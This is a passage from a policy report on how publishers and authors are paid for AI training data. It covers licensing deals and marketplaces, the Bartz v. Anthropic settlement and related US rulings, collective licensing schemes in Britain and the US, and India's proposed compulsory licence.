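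A contract takes roughly as much legal work for a small buyer as for a large one, so a publisher may not bother with small sales. Large developers can also pay partly in credits for their own AI services, which are worth more to the publisher than they cost the developer to provide. A start-up whose products nobody uses yet can't pay this way.

How much private deals disadvantage small developers depends on the law. If courts allow training on open web pages without permission, as they might in the United States, small developers are at a disadvantage only for paywalled text and live news. If courts require a licence for everything, the disadvantage extends to the whole training set. The current uncertainty also favours large companies, which can afford to sign deals and fight lawsuits at the same time. OpenAI has more than a dozen publishing partners and faces about a dozen lawsuits, while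 Perplexity faces around six with far less money to fight them.

### The Microsoft and Amazon marketplaces

A marketplace could cut the cost of dealing with small publishers by offering every seller the same contract. Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace with the AP, *USA Today*'s owner and People Inc. as launch partners, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The marketplace pays publishers each time their content is used. Its first buyer was Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, and Microsoft wants other developers to join. The Reuters Institute reports that Amazon is also trying a marketplace. Amazon's deal with Reach, the publisher of the *Mirror* and the *Express*, pays according to usage, and Reach's chief executive told staff that this let the company see more of how Amazon used its work.

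The standard contract solves only part of a small publisher's problem, because usage concentrates on well-known titles. In 2025 Perplexity set aside $42.5 million to share among publishers according to how often its users read, cited or otherwise used their work. A local paper that accounted for 0.01 per cent of that use would get $4,250, a fair return for no extra work but not enough to cover a reporter's salary.

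Publishers also have to trust whoever measures the use of their content. Microsoft runs the market, buys from it and measures its own purchases, so a publisher without audit rights cannot tell a fall in demand from an error in the log. ProRata measures how much each publisher contributed to an answer and promises publishers half the revenue. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, it had not yet paid any of them.

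Paying by use works best for retrieval, where each fetch can be counted. Training has no similar use to count, because a developer can copy an article once and benefit from it for as long as the model is in service. As more money moves into marketplaces, training becomes more likely to stay under flat fees or go unpaid.

### Market prices and new reporting

Published figures for private deals don't yet show a market price, although defenders argue that the deals establish what the content is worth. In March 2024 the chief executive of Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency, said that "there appears to be a market price evolving". *Press Gazette* cites reports that OpenAI was offering news organisations between $1 million and $5 million a year in 2024, while News Corp got about $50 million. Some of that gap reflects the size of News Corp's catalogue, but a small publisher cannot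 work out how much because most prices are secret. The deals still make it harder for developers to argue in court that licences are impossible to buy.

Licensing income can be small relative to a publisher's sales but significant to its profit. News Corp's deals with OpenAI and Meta could together bring in up to $25 million a quarter, about 1 per cent of its latest quarterly revenue of $2.28 billion. Almost all of that is profit because the articles already exist, and the company's net income for the quarter was $215 million. OpenAI pays partly in credits that News Corp can spend only on OpenAI's services. Smaller publishers receive much less. Future, which publishes *Tom's Guide*, described its payment from OpenAI as "not financially material".

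Publishers decide whether to spend licence fees on journalism. Axios, an American news company, is the clearest example of a publisher that did. It used OpenAI's money to open local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. The newsrooms add new local reporting, which most deals neglect, and their stories can appear in ChatGPT with links. The three-year agreement dates from January 2025, so by early 2028 the newsrooms will need either a renewal or enough local advertising to support themselves.

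## The Anthropic book settlement

A news publisher can still sell new stories to a developer that has already copied its archive, but a book publisher has less to withhold because anyone can buy a printed copy of most books. Anthropic collected millions of books without a licence to train on them, downloading many from pirate sites and later buying and scanning printed copies. Authors sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and won a $1.5 billion settlement over the pirated books, but the judge ruled that buying and scanning was lawful.

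### Pirated books and scanned books

In early 2021, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a pirated set of 196,640 books, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). That June he downloaded at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library, which is an online collection of pirated books or papers. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another shadow library, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogues listing titles, authors and ISBNs, the numbers that identify editions of books, while Books3 had only file names.

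Anthropic became uneasy about training on pirated books but kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". That spring, Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. Judge William Alsup, who heard the case, thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued the talks.

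Turvey's team instead bought printed books in bulk, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Each book became a PDF with page images and searchable text, and Anthropic compiled its own catalogue. The company spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year, according to a *Washington Post* report excerpted in *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026). The news site Harici reports that Anthropic often bought tens of thousands of books at a time from used-book dealers. The court documents hide the exact number of books and the total cost.

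Engineers chose different subsets of the library for different models. They valued books for their careful facts, organisation and storytelling. Alsup noted that Anthropic could have trained without books but would have had to spend more on staff writers, editing and computing.

### The June 2025 ruling

Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025, before trial, and considered each use of the books separately. He found that training was fair use because the models learned from the books to write something different. He reasoned that readers also learn from books and draw on them later, and that nobody expects them to pay each time they do.

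Alsup found that scanning was fair use for a narrower reason, because Anthropic had paid for each printed copy, the digital file replaced it, and the file never left the company. He held that copyright gave the authors no right to charge more for a digital copy than for a paper one. He refused to excuse the pirated library, which Anthropic had kept for any future purpose, including books it had decided never to train on.

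The authors did not claim that Claude had reproduced their books for users, and Anthropic had installed software to prevent such output. Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books and still ruled for Anthropic on training. He added that authors could bring a different case if infringing text reached users. The Munich court that ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics had evidence of such output.

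How much a model memorises varies widely. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports how much of individual books could be extracted from 14 models. For Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*, the share ranged from 0.59 per cent for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia to 5.46 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

Anthropic was reluctant to show what it had trained on. It gave the authors a spreadsheet listing the contents of its training mixes, then took it back. Judge Alsup treated gaps in the evidence as counting against the company. The European Parliament's proposed presumption of infringement would put similar pressure on every developer that failed to disclose its training data.

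### Kadrey v. Meta and other rulings

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case brought by 13 authors. Meta had also explored licences with publishers before turning to shadow libraries. Chhabria judged the downloads by their eventual purpose, which was training, so the fact that they were pirated did not decide the case. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

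Meta won largely because the authors offered little evidence that its models had harmed the market for their books. Chhabria expected better-prepared authors to win in many cases. He reasoned that a model that can produce endless romances or spy novels could crowd out human-written ones without copying a sentence from them. Alsup had dismissed that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competitors.

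The disagreement affects anyone who plans to buy and scan books. Alsup's reasoning allows a developer to train on a copy it has bought, but under Chhabria's, buying it offers little protection if authors can show that the model damages their sales.

In an earlier case, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas also ruled against a developer. He rejected Ross's fair use defence for training a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' material, because the tool competed with Thomson Reuters' own. Ross appealed. Alsup thought the case had little bearing on Claude, which generates new text. These are all trial-court decisions that other judges need not follow, and many other cases are pending. The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for rightsholders, put the number of AI copyright suits at more than 100 in June 2026 (Kupferschmid, *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation,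 It's the Backbone*), and Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new ones in one month.

### What the settlement covers

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. American law lets owners who registered their copyright in time claim statutory damages without proving a loss, usually at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 for wilful infringement. For the 482,460 works that the settlement eventually covered, that comes to between $362 million and $72 billion. The two sides agreed terms in August 2025, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*.

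To qualify, a book had to be in the LibGen or PiLiMi collections that Anthropic downloaded and have an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. Its owner also had to have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Books that appeared only in Books3 did not qualify.

The owners gave up claims over Anthropic's copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They kept the right to sue over anything its models produce and over later conduct. Anthropic must destroy its pirated copies of their books, but it keeps the scanned books and the models. Martínez-Olguín rejected requests to delete the models or ban training on scanned books because those requests were outside the scope of the settlement. The settlement does not include a licence, so Anthropic would need a lawful copy of any book it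 wanted to use again.

Accounts conflict over what the pirated books contributed to Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic used them to train the chatbot. In the settlement, Anthropic stated that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic trained models on portions of both, which is consistent with that statement if those models were never released commercially. The statement does not cover Books3. Outsiders cannot check these accounts without a record of the data used to train each model.

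### Who gets the money

Owners had claimed 91.3 per cent of the listed works by April 2026, an unusually high rate for a class action. Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.5 million. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites a calculation that each claimed work should receive about $3,127 after fees and costs. Authors and publishers usually split that equally if the publishing contract is still in force. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million.

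The settlement's administrator expected to send the first payments in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement. The first instalment is about 70 per cent of each award, or roughly $1,100 for an author who splits the money with a publisher. The rest will follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund, due in September 2027 (AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*). Claimants who disagree about how to split the award for a work will be paid later.

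Two law firm groups appealed over fees in August, and a class member filed a late appeal over matters including the exclusion of unregistered books. In September the two sides agreed that the settlement had taken effect, provided no late appeal goes forward, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026). About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have filed their own group of lawsuits.

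### A used copy or a licence

The price of scanning is secret, but the reported figures allow a rough estimate of the total cost per book. If "tens of millions of dollars" means $20 million to $90 million, and "millions of books" means two to nine million, each book cost an average of about $2 to $45, including scanning.

Licences cost far more. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors a three-year AI training licence at $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher. Academic publishers have sold licences in bulk. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) cites a deal in which Taylor & Francis licensed more than 3,000 journals for about $10 million.

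| Source | Approximate price | What the developer gets | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used book, scanned | $2–45 per book | A scan it may keep but not share | Bookseller and scanning contractor |
| HarperCollins licence | $5,000 per book | Permission to train for three years | Author and publisher |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,127 per claimed book, after costs | An end to past claims, and no right to keep the pirated copy | Author and publisher |
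| Taylor & Francis licence | At most $3,300 per journal | Permission to train on many articles | Publisher |

A million books of 100,000 words each contain about 130 billion tokens. At the prices above, a developer could scan them for between $2 million and $45 million, while licensing them at HarperCollins's price would cost $5 billion. A developer confident in Alsup's ruling has little reason to pay that. It might still buy licences to protect itself against claims based on Chhabria's theory, or to use books that exist only as e-books, which sellers usually supply under contracts that restrict copying.

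Scanning printed books is good for data quality in most respects. The text has been edited, and the scan preserves the title and copyright pages, which identify the author, publisher and year. Text-recognition software makes some mistakes, especially with tables and equations. Bulk buying from used-book dealers probably also favours titles that sold well in print over self-published e-books and books in languages with small second-hand markets.

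Authors earn nothing when a used copy of their book is sold, and may never learn of the sale. The seller may not know what the books are for either. Fortune (2026) describes a bulk order emailed to a Dutch bookseller that did not mention AI or explain its purpose. The developer can have an excellent private record of where its text came from while no one else has one.

### The Works List as a public record

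The settlement's Works List is far more specific than the summaries that European law requires. A European summary might name LibGen as a source, but it would not have to name the books in it. Authors can search the Works List on the settlement website for a particular book. If the book is listed, Anthropic downloaded it, but the list doesn't show whether Anthropic trained on it. Anthropic may also have downloaded books that aren't listed, because the list leaves out books that failed the registration tests.

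The list exists partly because Anthropic kept the pirated files and their catalogues. The lawyers used those catalogues and commercial book data to match downloaded files to copyright registrations. If Anthropic had deleted everything after training, the authors would have had much less evidence. Once the company destroys the files, the list will be one of the main public records of what it took.

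Compiling the list exposed several weaknesses in book metadata:

- **Duplicates.** Anthropic had downloaded five copies of Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*, so a count of files was no guide to the number of works. The list instead counts copyright registration numbers.
- **Group registrations.** One registration can cover several works, and a list organised by registration number may then count them as one. Some authors objected to how the list handled such cases, but Martínez-Olguín overruled them because works left off the list keep their claims.
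- **Missing registrations.** One author complained that a publisher had failed to register three of her books, which made them ineligible, and would still receive half the money for the two it had registered.
- **Foreign books.** Eight Italian publishing houses were among those that asked the court to widen the class or the list. Few foreign publishers have much reason to register their books in Washington.

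To find the owners, the administrator combined records from more than 170 publishers, authors' groups, the Copyright Office, Amazon and web searches, and identified 594,945 people and companies who might hold rights in the listed works. The court put the administrator's expenses at about $15 million, or $31 per work. That is a small part of a $3,000 payment, but probably more than buying and scanning a typical book would cost. A licensing scheme that paid $20 per title would have difficulty covering that expense.

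The ownership information that claimants supplied will mostly stay private. When an author and a publisher take a dispute to the court-appointed referee, their contracts remain under seal. The public therefore gets a list of books but no register of who can license them, and the next developer or collecting society that wants to pay for these books will have to repeat much of the work of identifying the rights holders.

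### What Books3 taught the models

Jia and Nagaraj tried to measure what models gained from pirated books by testing the models' recall of individual books. They assembled 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. From each, they aimed to take 100 short passages that contained exactly one name, hide the name, and ask six models to fill it in. This required the full text of every book, which they got from LibGen.

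Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would mislead, because famous books are more likely both to be in the collection and to be discussed elsewhere on the web. Jia and Nagaraj avoided this problem by using the year of publication. The shadow library behind Books3 was especially active in the 2010s, so a book from 2018 was much more likely to be included than one from 2022. If, after allowing for popularity, the year affects a model's knowledge of a book only through Books3, then differences between years show the effect of access.

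| Model | Average share of names correct | Estimated gain from Books3, in percentage points | Gain relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
| Llama 8B | 4% | 0.1 (no clear effect) | – |

Access to Books3 gave GPT-4o about two more correct names in every hundred. The effect was larger for less popular books. A model can learn the characters of a famous novel from reviews, summaries and fan sites, but the full text may be its only source for an obscure one. In the Swiss experiment on crawler blocking, copies on other sites similarly made up for much of the missing *New York Times* text.

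For the most popular books, the estimated effect was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. It is hard to see why reading *The Catcher in the Rye* would make a model worse at naming its characters, so the method may be measuring something besides access. Other shadow libraries may have had similar gaps in their coverage of recent years, in which case some of the effect attributed to Books3 is due to them. A 2022 book has also had less time to attract discussion than a 2018 one, and a count of reviews may not fully capture that difference.

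In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag objects to the conclusions drawn from the test. He argues that filling in a hidden name measures memorisation and shows almost nothing about how well a model summarises, translates or reasons. He is right that a 23 per cent gain on this test does not make a model 23 per cent better. But recall matters when a reader asks a chatbot about a little-known history book, and training on the full text seems to help with that.

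Based on these results, writers of obscure books could argue for higher fees, because developers have fewer substitutes for their work. Both the settlement and the HarperCollins offer instead pay a flat sum per title, regardless of how obscure the book is.

### Does liability lead to licences?

Rich companies can survive large damages more easily. Anthropic could agree to pay $1.5 billion in four instalments and stay in business. A start-up that had downloaded only Books3, which was once freely available online, would owe about $590 million at $3,000 a book if every title qualified. The penalty depends on how many works a developer copied, regardless of its revenue or how useful the books were.

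Scanning is less of a barrier. Even at $45 a book, a small company could scan 50,000 books for $2.25 million. But Alsup's reasoning relied on the files staying inside the company that bought the paper copies. Developers therefore cannot safely pool their scans, and an open project such as the Common Pile could not publish them. Each developer has to buy and scan the same books separately, and that cost, like a fixed licence fee, is harder on small companies.

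Supporters of liability argue that developers will negotiate only if copying without permission is expensive. Anthropic's history partly supports them. Legal worries pushed the company away from pirated books, and it contacted publishers, but it stopped negotiating after it found a cheaper lawful source. Liability for piracy made stolen copies expensive, but it encouraged buying used books, which pays authors nothing.

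Liability should do more to encourage licensing of material that a developer cannot buy secondhand, such as subscription journals and live news. Anthropic's reported deal with the Associated Press fits that pattern. For ordinary books, the market for licences depends much more on whether judges accept Chhabria's argument about lost sales. If they do, even a developer that has bought every book it uses will have a reason to resume licensing talks with publishers.

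## Voluntary collective licences in the United Kingdom and the United States

A developer that wanted to license a million books would have to negotiate with thousands of publishers, whereas a collecting society can offer it a single contract. Since 2024, societies in Britain and the United States have been adapting their photocopying licences to cover AI. Thousands of publishers have shown interest, but few AI companies have bought a licence.

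### How a collecting society works

A rightsholder gives a society a mandate to license particular uses of their work. The works covered by all its mandates form the society's repertoire. The society sets a tariff, which may depend on a customer's staff numbers or revenue, and collects data on what customers copied. It then deducts its costs from the fees and divides the rest under its distribution rules. A mandate covers only the uses it lists, so a publisher that joined for photocopying hasn't necessarily agreed to AI training.

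News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101 Handout* (2025), a guide from an American publishers' trade group, distinguishes societies from agents and marketplaces. An agent negotiates on a publisher's behalf for a fee of perhaps 10 per cent, and a marketplace usually lets each publisher set its own price. A society takes over the rights and grants the licence itself. The model comes from music. According to Copyright Clearance Center's *Creating Solutions* (2021), the first major American example was a licence that let bars and radio stations play songs by many composers, and the model later spread to text because of the photocopier.

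In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) belongs to four societies, one for writers, one for publishers and two for visual artists and picture owners. It sells licences to organisations and passes the money to the four societies, which pay their members. Nobody can trace the ownership of every extract an office copies, so CLA shares the revenue among all the relevant rightsholders. The writers' society, ALCS, has more exact rules for television scripts (ALCS, 2024). A sole author gets the whole of the writers' share, co-authors split it equally unless they have agreed otherwise, and the amount depends on the programme's length in minutes.

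Voluntary collective licences reach many people but pay modest amounts. Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), the publishers' society, represents more than 4,500 publishers and distributed over £48 million in 2024/25, an average of about £10,700 each. That total covers all uses, yet it is not much more than the $50 million a year that News Corp reportedly gets from OpenAI.

### The British training licence

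The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) announced in April 2025 that it was developing a text-only licence for generative AI, which would cover training, fine-tuning and retrieval. *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence* gave the third quarter of 2025 as the launch date and described the aim as paying publishers and authors who could not negotiate their own deals.

The societies were still assembling the repertoire in March 2026, when PLS began asking publishers to opt in. Any publisher of books, magazines, journals or digital news may join, whether or not it belongs to PLS. Tobitt (2026) reported in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* that publishers that join choose which works to include and supply the content for an online store built by CLA. AI companies would pay to access the store. CLA was then in early discussions with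 them, and no developer appears to have bought the licence since.

Tom West, who runs Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), gave Tobitt three reasons to expect AI developers to buy licences. He said that good text is getting harder to collect because websites are blocking crawlers, that lawsuits make a licence look safer than copying, and that developers need people to keep writing because the web is filling with low-quality text.

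The first reason is the most persuasive, especially for specialist publishers whose work has few substitutes. The third is weaker because every developer benefits if publishers survive, including those that paid nothing, so each has an incentive to let the others pay. The second depends on the law, and British law gives developers little reason to hurry. A court held that an image generator made by Stability AI did not store Getty Images' pictures and so was not an infringing copy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026). The case is under appeal. If the ruling stands, a company that trains its model abroad can argue that it needs no licence to offer it in Britain.

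CLA has had more success with a smaller product. It has added permissions to its business and public-sector licences that let employees copy published material into AI prompts but exclude training. These sell more easily because the customers already hold a CLA licence and need only accept a new clause. Customers agree to let CLA audit their records up to twice a year, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*. In July 2026 PLS consulted publishers on extending the permissions to schools and universities and on including publishers by default, according to ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* (2026).

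### The Copyright Clearance Center

The Copyright Clearance Center, the main American society for published text, had already added AI rights to its annual licence for companies on 1 July 2024, according to Publishers Weekly's *CCC Launches Collective Licensing for AI*. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) describes this as the first collective licence for using copyrighted material in AI systems inside a company. The annual licence covers millions of works. For example, a drug company could use it to let its chemists question an internal AI system about published papers, but not to build a chatbot for the public.

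Wolters Kluwer counts the Center's Collective AI License among the early attempts at collective licensing for AI. No major developer appears to have announced that it trains on works licensed this way. The Center's customers are companies that use AI, so the licence improves their compliance and records but does not change the data used to train the underlying model.

### Really Simple Licensing and the Yahoo deal

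The RSL Collective, a newer American collective, grew out of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format that lets a website add machine-readable licence terms to robots.txt. The site can offer its pages free, ask for attribution, or charge by subscription, by the crawl or each time a model uses the content in an answer, according to Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard*. A sample from the RSL Collective identifies the pages covered (in this case the whole site), lists the permitted uses (all AI uses) and links to a standard licence that sets the payment.

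This removes much of the work of finding an owner and learning the terms. But crawlers can ignore the terms, as they can other robots.txt rules, and reposted copies lose them.

Doug Leeds, a former chief executive of Ask.com, and Eckart Walther, who helped create the RSS format for news feeds, set up a non-profit collective to negotiate for sites that use RSL. In November 2026 it became the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, and announced its first customer, Yahoo. Schwartz (2026) reported in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* that Yahoo will pay to use members' content in Scout, its AI search engine.

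Yahoo pays one blanket fee linked to revenue. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Leeds would not disclose the amount. A fee linked to revenue suits small developers better than the flat fees in most private deals. If the rate were 5 per cent, a start-up with $1 million in sales would pay $50,000, and a company with $1 billion would pay $50 million.

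The collective then divides the fee by use. According to the extract in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*, it considers whether the system displayed an article or used it for grounding or retrieval, and whether the answer credited the publisher. An article that Scout used to check one fact could earn less than detailed election results that it displayed and credited to the Associated Press.

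Scout runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude and finds web pages through Microsoft's Bing, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Yahoo is therefore paying to use content in Scout's answers, and the deal does not change the data Anthropic used to train Claude. Yahoo is also an unusually sympathetic buyer because it owns news sites and backed RSL in 2025, so its signing is weak evidence that OpenAI or Google would pay.

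Mather Economics, a firm that analyses data for publishers, estimated that collective licensing could bring publishers between 15 and 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. Guaglione reports that the estimate combines the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic with a model of how training data improves AI. The content might be worth that much under the firm's assumptions, but neither company has agreed to pay anything close to that share.

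### Dividing a fee pool

Suppose a developer pays a society £10 million a year for 1.5 million works, and the society keeps 10 per cent for its costs. The table shows two ways to divide the remaining £9 million.

| Works | Number | Share of all uses | Payment per work, equal shares | Payment per work, weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most used | 1,000 | 40% | £6 | £3,600 |
| Regularly used | 99,000 | 50% | £6 | £45 |
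| Rarely used | 1,400,000 | 10% | £6 | £0.64 |

Equal shares are small because a licence has to cover many works to be useful. An author who splits the £6 with a publisher gets £3. The administrator of the Anthropic settlement spent about $31 per work on finding and paying owners, so a society has to spend far less per work, mainly by having members register their own works. Equal shares have the advantage that the society needs only a list of the works it licensed.

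Weighting by use pays the most useful works properly, but someone must log each use and match it to the right owner. If a tenth of the uses in the middle row came from copies on other websites, and the log credited those websites, the real owners would lose £450,000. The developer holds the log, so the society needs the right to audit it. Rijo's *Judge Mehta dismisses Penske's Google AI Overviews antitrust suit* (2026) reports that SPUR, a coalition of British news organisations, has published the first version of a standard for tracking how AI systems use content. A shared format would make the logs easier to check and compare.

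For training, a collecting society could instead weight payments by the number of tokens from each work in the final training mix. The developer would then have to track each work through every stage of filtering, and a publisher whose pages it discarded would earn nothing. Unlike a flat fee divided equally, this tariff would give developers a direct financial reason to preserve provenance.

The choice of payment rule can also affect which creators keep supplying data. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' work alongside AI output trained on it. Under equal sharing, a weaker creator keeps supplying data even after AI has taken all her sales. If payments depend on how much each creator's data improves the AI, creators whose data add little may leave. The model has only two creators and one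 platform, but a collecting society faces the same trade-off. Payments that reward the most useful works could drive out obscure ones, which give a repertoire much of its variety.

### Is collective licensing feasible?

Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, assessed collective licensing of AI training data in a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. As summarised in *At the boundary* (Ho, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026), she argues that large publishers may manage to license training data themselves, but individual authors face such high transaction costs that collective licensing is infeasible without some intervention. She examines two possible interventions, a legal right to payment and a levy on companies that commercialise AI models, and finds normative, economic and practical problems that any scheme would have to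 solve.

She had raised more specific objections in an earlier law review article. She argued that the licence would have to be extremely broad because generative AI uses every kind of content, that the parties would have to decide whether a developer pays once or every time it trains, and that administration would be difficult and expensive. Stephens lists these objections in *Using Copyrighted Content to Train AI* but disagrees with her.

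According to the Wolters Kluwer analysis, a voluntary scheme covers only rightsholders who know about it and take part, and small creators often lack the time or knowledge to do so. Because the repertoire is incomplete, the licence doesn't give developers legal certainty. If a society licensed 60 per cent of the books in a training set, the developer would still need a legal defence for the other 40 per cent, and that defence would probably cover all of them. Societies also have little leverage over developers that can negotiate directly with the largest publishers. EU member states' answers to a 2025 questionnaire confirmed that such licences remain rare there.

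Societies answer that they have solved this kind of problem before. West says that British societies have 40 years' experience of clearing permissions at scale. *Collective Management* (Gervais and Finlay, 2026), a paper by two copyright lawyers that the Copyright Clearance Center hosts on its website, calls societies "uniquely equipped" to help rightsholders earn money from AI. In WAN-IFRA's *RSL's AI use compensation plan for news* (2026), a representative of the RSL Collective says that one contract could save AI companies from making 100,000 separate deals. *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* (Stratton, 2025) blames developers for putting speed ahead of compliance and then calling licences impossible.

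These answers work for professional publishing because the owners are identifiable, many already belong to a society, and the photocopying licences show that members accept rough shares. They are much weaker for the rest of the web. Sag argues that collective payment cannot work at internet scale, and no society represents casual writers. Samuelson and the societies disagree partly because they have different sets of works in mind.

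The practicality of licensing may affect whether US courts treat unlicensed training as fair use, according to ProMarket. Collecting societies therefore have a reason to offer licences before there is demand, and developers have a reason not to buy them, since each purchase is evidence that a market exists.

### What the two governments concluded

The U.S. Copyright Office favoured letting voluntary licensing develop without government intervention. In its May 2025 report, it suggested considering extended collective licences only where the market fails for particular kinds of work. It also suggested that the Justice Department provide guidance on the risk that publishers who set prices together might break antitrust law. Courts have accepted collective licences when buyers remain free to deal directly with owners.

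The Internet Licensing Collective's contracts are non-exclusive, which meets that condition. But a non-exclusive society has less bargaining power, because its most valuable members can sell licences separately at any time.

The British government at first preferred an exception like the EU's, with an opt-out for rightsholders. In its consultation, 81 per cent of respondents wanted a licence to be required in all cases, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, and creators had a strong reason to take part. In March 2026 the government dropped its proposal, saying that it "no longer has a preferred option". A House of Lords committee had just recommended a "licensing-first" policy and more detailed disclosure of training data than the EU requires, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and copyright* (2026). The government's reply in May confirmed that it no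 longer favoured the opt-out, but did not settle what would replace it.

*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites the government's economic assessment of the options, which found that a concentrated market of AI developers can weaken rightsholders' negotiating position and that most reported deals are between large companies. The assessment does not include a remedy. Pooling rights is an obvious one, since publishers would no longer sell alone, but they would still have few buyers, and those developers could decline to buy.

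### What developers would get

An opt-in repertoire should have better provenance than almost any web crawl. The rightsholder has agreed, the licence states the permitted uses, and the society has a continuing reason to keep accurate ownership records because it needs them to pay owners. But the records belong to the society and its customer, and outsiders learn little from them unless the society publishes the repertoire.

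Most collective licences give permission to use works but don't supply copies of them. Reema Selhi of DACS, the British visual artists' society, drew this distinction for the UK Parliament, describing AI companies' agreements with publishers and image banks as content deals rather than copyright licences. Holders of the Copyright Clearance Center's licence must already have the articles, for instance through a subscription. Scout fetches ILC members' pages from the web. CLA's store is the exception, because publishers supply the content themselves, so developers could receive clean files instead of scraped pages.

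The store would be small for a pretraining dataset. If each of PLS's 4,500 publishers contributed 100 books of 100,000 words, the store would hold about 58 billion tokens, or 1 per cent of the Olmo 3 mix. Its value would come from medical and other specialist texts and edited non-fiction, the kinds of text that helped models in the Swiss and Norwegian experiments.

Several kinds of work would be missing. Some British magazines license through NLA Media Access, which is planning its own scheme, and large publishers may prefer private deals. Self-published authors and small foreign presses are less likely to hear about the opt-in. Books whose copyright owners can't be found stay out because no one can sign for them. The British repertoire contains almost no casual writing, the kind of text the Comma models most needed. The American collective could offer more of it if platforms such as Reddit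 and Medium, which supported RSL, licensed their users' posts through the collective.

PLS has asked about including publishers by default, which could fill some of these gaps, but only for publishers that already have a relationship with the society. Covering everyone else would require legislation that extends a licence to non-members, which Australia began to consider in 2026.

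## India's proposed compulsory licence

A committee advising the Indian government has proposed a compulsory licence that would let developers train on every copyrighted work they can lawfully access, in return for a share of their revenue. Rightsholders could not opt out, as they usually can under an extended collective licence, which also covers those who never joined a collecting society. *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, describes the plan as probably the most comprehensive government attempt so far to ensure payment for copyrighted works used in AI.

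### Permission, price and payment

The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which handles copyright in India, formed a committee in April 2025 and published its working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), on 8 December. Under the proposed plan, rightsholders could not withhold their works from training. A developer would still need lawful access, so it would have to buy a book or subscribe to a paywalled newspaper before training on it.

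A government-appointed committee would set the royalty rate, and courts could review it. The royalty would be a percentage of global revenue with no minimum threshold, and the rate would be reviewed every three years, according to *Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright* from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at Jindal Global Law School. Himani Pande, a senior DPIIT official, said that developers would owe nothing until they commercialised a model, according to a news report on LexisNexis. A university that trained a model for research and never sold it would therefore pay nothing.

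Developers would pay a new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), which rightsholders would create and the government would designate by law. Its members would be collecting societies, one for each class of works. These societies would pay anyone who had registered a work, including non-members. *AI Training and Copyright in India*, a guide by the law firm Intepat, adds that a welfare fund would hold the royalties for fields with no organised representation.

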